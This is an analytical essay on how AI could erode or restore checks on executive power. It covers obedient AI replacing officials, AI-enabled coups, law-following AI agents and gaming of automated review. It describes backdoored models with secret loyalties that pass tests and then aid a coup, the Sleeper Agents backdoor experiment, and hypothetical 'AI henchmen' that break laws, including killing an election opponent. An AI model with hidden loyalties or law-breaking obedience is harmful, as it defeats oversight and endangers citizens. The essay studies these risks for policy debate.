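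Israel and Hungary created stronger offices to represent future generations, but legislators later abolished Israel's and weakened Hungary's, and future generations could not vote against them. Israel's commissioner, appointed in 2001, could demand information from public bodies and could delay bills by asking for time to comment. Some legislators thought this gave the commissioner too much power over their work. Legislators appointed no successor when the term ended in 2006, and they later abolished the office. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints and challenge environmentally harmful decisions in court. Under the new constitution that took effect in 2012, the commissioner became a deputy to the general ombudsman, with fewer independent powers.

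## How AI could weaken or strengthen the checks themselves

AI could weaken a check by replacing the people the check depends on. This would not require a vote by legislators, as abolishing Israel's commissioner for future generations did. Earlier technologies, such as the telegraph, helped leaders direct their subordinates, but leaders still needed subordinates, who could refuse orders. A leader whose AI systems could do the subordinates' jobs would need far fewer subordinates.

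### Officials who refuse, delay, leak or testify

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not carried out the order. Within three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the protesters outside and the passive behavior of soldiers and police.

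If AI systems had been doing the soldiers' work, each kind of resistance would have depended on how somebody had designed them.

People refuse unlawful orders partly from conscience and partly because they could go to prison for obeying. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that neither reason applies to AI systems, and that developers will make them obedient unless the law requires otherwise. Current models refuse some requests, but only because a company trained them to. A company can also refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not drop two restrictions on military use. A government can avoid either kind of refusal by changing suppliers or using a model that anyone can download and modify.

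Delay gives judges and legislators time to step in. A large group of AI agents might finish an unlawful operation before a court could issue an injunction, and the victims could then sue only for money.

Leaks exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Engineers who build AI systems for secret work will design them to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to give the most controversial jobs to these systems rather than to people.

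Testimony is the one check that AI might improve. An AI agent's complete log would be better evidence than an officer's recollection, provided that somebody outside the chain of command kept a copy, since the user might be able to erase the agent's memory. But an agent would not testify against its user in return for a lighter sentence.

Most of this has not happened yet. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in May 2026 that AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. According to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The check that officials provide by refusing orders is also weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. Caputo cites 2026 rules under which some career officials can be fired at will, which makes refusing riskier for them.

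### The unitary artificial executive

The reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* reflects the unitary executive theory, under which a president must control everyone who uses executive power. In practice, no president could supervise nearly three million employees. Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could make such control practical. He describes five mechanisms. The first four in the table expand what a president can do, and the last gives the president control over how the whole executive branch acts.

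| Mechanism | What existed by late 2025 | What Rozenshtein forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | More than 40 national emergencies in force, with courts usually deferring to presidents | AI attacks come so often that emergency surveillance never ends |
| Perfect enforcement | A face recognition company with over 60 billion images | A system finds every visa overstay and orders action on each |
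| Information dominance | A Chinese company's system for personalized propaganda | A president floods social media with tailored messages during a scandal |
| Secret and inexplicable security decisions | Federal systems that block over a billion suspicious network requests a year | Military AI counterattacks a foreign network before any officer knows |
| Control of the executive branch | AI that sorted federal employees' replies to official emails | A model trained on the president's statements checks every memo |

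One argument about enforcement is that legislatures set harsh penalties assuming officials will ignore minor violations. If officials use AI to catch every violation, the laws become much harsher without any amendment. But the government would still need the capacity to punish the violations it finds, and immigration courts already have long backlogs. A government that can find an offense by almost anyone and then choose whom to pursue may be a more immediate danger than one that pursues everybody.

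The forecast about propaganda is the least convincing, partly because a president's opponents would have AI too. Courts let the government speak as much as it likes, but Rozenshtein's scenario also has officials persuading social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

The fourth mechanism draws on what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Even an AI system's designers cannot fully explain its decisions, and classification hides the system from everyone else. A rule like the 72-hour notice that Malik and colleagues proposed would give overseers a record of who authorized the system to act, though it would not stop a three-minute operation.

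Rozenshtein's main evidence for the fifth mechanism is the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group that President Trump set up in January 2025. The group used an AI model to classify employees' replies to an offer of resignation, and later to assess from their weekly reports whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein reasons that such a system could also be used to look for disloyalty. That is plausible, but sorting emails is far more limited than steering every decision an agency makes. The legal half of the mechanism has advanced further, because the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* eight months after his lecture.

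### AI-enabled coups

A more extreme forecast comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) they ask how a few people, or even one, could use AI more capable than humans to take over an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
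- Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later join a coup, and AI systems that help build their successors might pass the loyalty on.
- A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy to gain power over everybody else.

These dangers could lead to a military coup, to an elected leader gradually removing the limits on their power, or to a private group building an armed force. The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other units did not intervene.

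Nobody has attempted such a coup, so this is a forecast about AI more capable and more widely used than today's. The best experimental evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hide a behavior. It wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a secret loyalty could survive testing, but it does not show that any deployed model has one, because the researchers trained the behavior in deliberately.

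A military coup would also need large numbers of armed robots or automated command systems. In a democracy, the legislature would have to fund these over several annual budgets, which gives it time to ask whom they obey. An elected leader who gradually removes checks needs only software that agencies are already buying for other reasons, so this could become possible sooner than a coup.

The report proposes safeguards for both developers and governments. Developers would train their systems not to help anyone seize power, have auditors check them for secret loyalties, and give several outside groups access to their most capable models. Governments would set rules for official uses of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their systems do not share a flaw.

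### One government project or several companies

Some people expect the US government to take over or merge the leading AI projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it will and should. He would rather trust a government that has courts, elections and an established chain of command than the head of a private company. A single project could also protect its models from theft more easily, and American companies would no longer have a reason to neglect safety to beat each other.

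In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably be a mistake. They were unsure whether a merger would slow the race with China or improve security, but thought it would clearly concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, none can easily dominate the others. An outside expert can compare their claims, and an employee who objects to one company's conduct can go to another.

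Having more AI projects increases the danger of an accident, as the unilateralist's curse suggests, but it also makes it more likely that somebody can resist an attempt to seize power. The right number of projects depends on which danger is greater. But competition does not always act as a check. For example, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

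The legal basis of a merged project may matter as much as the number of projects. The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission were both single government projects, but only the second had much oversight from Congress. An AI project that a president created by order, with classified funding, would have fewer checks than today's companies, which face lawsuits, competitors and state laws. A project that Congress created, with its own inspectors inside, could have more checks than those companies.

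### AI agents that follow the law

The most detailed proposal for restoring the check that officials provide is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so would help their user and seems worth the risk. In one scenario, a president in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

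Existing law is written for cases in which a person does the harm. If a prison warden maliciously withholds a prisoner's medicine, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law. An AI system that ran the prison would not count as a "person" under that law, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner might have nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law give AI agents duties without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for a parallel, because it recognizes certain entities that lack legal personality.

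For sensitive government work, the proposal would also require an agency to show that an AI agent reliably follows the law before using it. Congress could declare any official act by an untested agent void, or require the government to run its agents on chips that will not run uncertified ones.

The hardest problem is who decides what is lawful, and each answer gives power to somebody:

- The agent could rely on its own reading of the law. If that reading were eccentric, it might act on it in thousands of cases before anyone noticed.
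- It could predict what a court would decide. This keeps the decision with judges, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore its chances of hiding the evidence or getting a presidential pardon.
- It could defer to the Justice Department's lawyers, who usually interpret the law for the executive branch. In 2002 those lawyers approved waterboarding, so an agent that deferred to them would have gone along with it.
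- It could follow the rulings of trial judges. One judge could then change the behavior of every government agent in the country. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random.

Predicting how courts would rule, with a panel to settle disputes, looks like the best of these because it keeps the final decision outside the executive. But a law-following agent would still do harmful things that the law allows. It would carry out the perfect enforcement of immigration law that Rozenshtein describes, and under a dictatorship it would enforce the dictator's laws. The proposal is also still at the research stage. More than 40 scholars discussed it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached a consensus.

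### Auditors and a fourth power

Somebody has to test whether an AI agent follows the law and confirm that the agency installed the version that passed. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems, but warns that the agencies under inspection might capture the office. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office in 2025. The auditors would be better protected at the Government Accountability Office, because only Congress can remove its head. The office would still need a legal right to examine the systems, and the executive might resist this, citing secrecy.

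*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, although some systems now make important decisions with little human involvement. It proposes treating such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and designing checks among all four. Its framework traces five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. It does not claim that AI systems are conscious or should have the rights of persons.

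The framework helps identify shifts of power that happen without a vote, such as when an agency begins to accept nearly every recommendation an AI system makes. It fits less well with Madison's theory of rival ambitions. An AI system that a company or president controls adds to its controller's power, and running a million copies of it doesn't make it any more independent of that controller. Calling the system an actor could also help the people responsible for it avoid blame. The term would fit best if AI systems began to pursue aims that neither their developers nor their users had chosen.

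### How AI could help overseers and elected leaders

AI could also make checks easier to use. Caputo argues that government has become too complicated for the people who oversee it. A recent change to one air pollution limit took three years, attracted 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Most congressional staff members cover many other subjects, and few have time to read such a record.

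Caputo proposes an AI system that would let legislators question an agency's analysis. They could ask which assumptions produced a cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered, and whether the benefits would still exceed the costs if the agency put a lower value on preventing a death. The system could also alert legislators when an agency started to read a statute more broadly than before. AI could make routine inspection quicker, although voters would still give legislators little credit for it.

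Congress's own support agencies or a revived Office of Technology Assessment could run the system. That would be better than letting the agency under review run it, because that agency could make the system emphasize the benefits of its own policies. Staff would still have to check the answers against the documents, because AI models can invent evidence. And the system could read only what the executive handed over. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the government's AI systems could be built to report to committees or answer subpoenas automatically. That would help Congress get information the executive might withhold, but a president would probably object that it violated executive privilege.

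Caputo wants agencies to keep a file of tests and records on each AI system. He says his plan would fail unless the effort needed to check these systems grows more slowly than the complexity of what they do. Otherwise, the files would just be more paperwork. He also thinks AI should explain choices about values, such as how to weigh jobs against clean air, and leave the decisions to people.

There is also a democratic argument for obedient AI. Voters elect a president to carry out policies, and unelected officials who quietly obstruct lawful ones are overruling the voters. In 1948, President Truman ordered the armed forces to end racial segregation, but the army kept segregated units for several more years. Obedient AI systems would have carried out the order at once. AI systems can also be easier to correct. A court that finds an error in one system can have it fixed in every later case,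 while reversing one human examiner's decision may not change how other examiners decide.

This argument is strong for lawful orders, and AI agents that follow the law would in principle preserve most of the benefit. It is weaker when an order's legality is unclear, because a slow or reluctant official gives others time to object.

### Rules that a later government can exploit

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to show how well-meant rules for government AI could help a later government abuse it. The model has three stages:

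- The government sets up safeguards, such as limits on who can use a review system and ways for people to challenge its decisions. These are slow to change.
- Under pressure to save money, agencies use AI for more and more decisions. They have too few staff to examine every doubtful case, so they write standard criteria that sort each proposed action into "pass" or "flag".
- A new government takes over. If it wants to weaken the limits on its power, it can break the law openly. It can also submit one version of a plan after another until the system passes one.

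Suppose each version has a 2% chance of passing and then surviving long enough to do serious damage. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five attempts and about 64% with 50. In an ordinary agency, someone who wanted to try 50 versions would have to show them to many officials, any of whom might object or call a reporter.

Standard rules therefore have two effects. They make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also make the system more predictable for people who want to get around it. The first effect shrinks as the rules become stricter, because most of the obvious abuses are already gone. These invented numbers show what can happen under a government that wants to abuse the system:

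| How standardized the rules are | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Disguised abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Moderately | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Highly | 10% | 40% | 46% |

The last column is one minus the chance that both fail, so the first row is 1 − (0.60 × 0.95). Standardization makes the country safer up to a point, after which more of it makes the country less safe.

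In the model, the risk can also outlast the budget crisis that pushed agencies to automate. A later democratic government may want to undo part of the automation, but rebuilding is expensive, so it may stop before the risk returns to its earlier level.

In a more detailed version of Peterson's model, the risk always falls when outsiders can check the records and always rises when insiders can learn the criteria. Agencies could therefore continue the review and keep full records for courts and legislators, but limit how many drafts officials may test, separate the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and speed up appeals. Hiding the criteria from the public would not help, because the people exploiting them would work for the government.

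The result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. If clearer rules removed enough of the legal gray area, abuse would be harder to disguise and the danger could disappear. Peterson suggests comparing agencies after a change of government to see whether those with more automated review approve a larger share of disputed actions. The comparison would be most informative after the election of a government that wanted to abuse the system.
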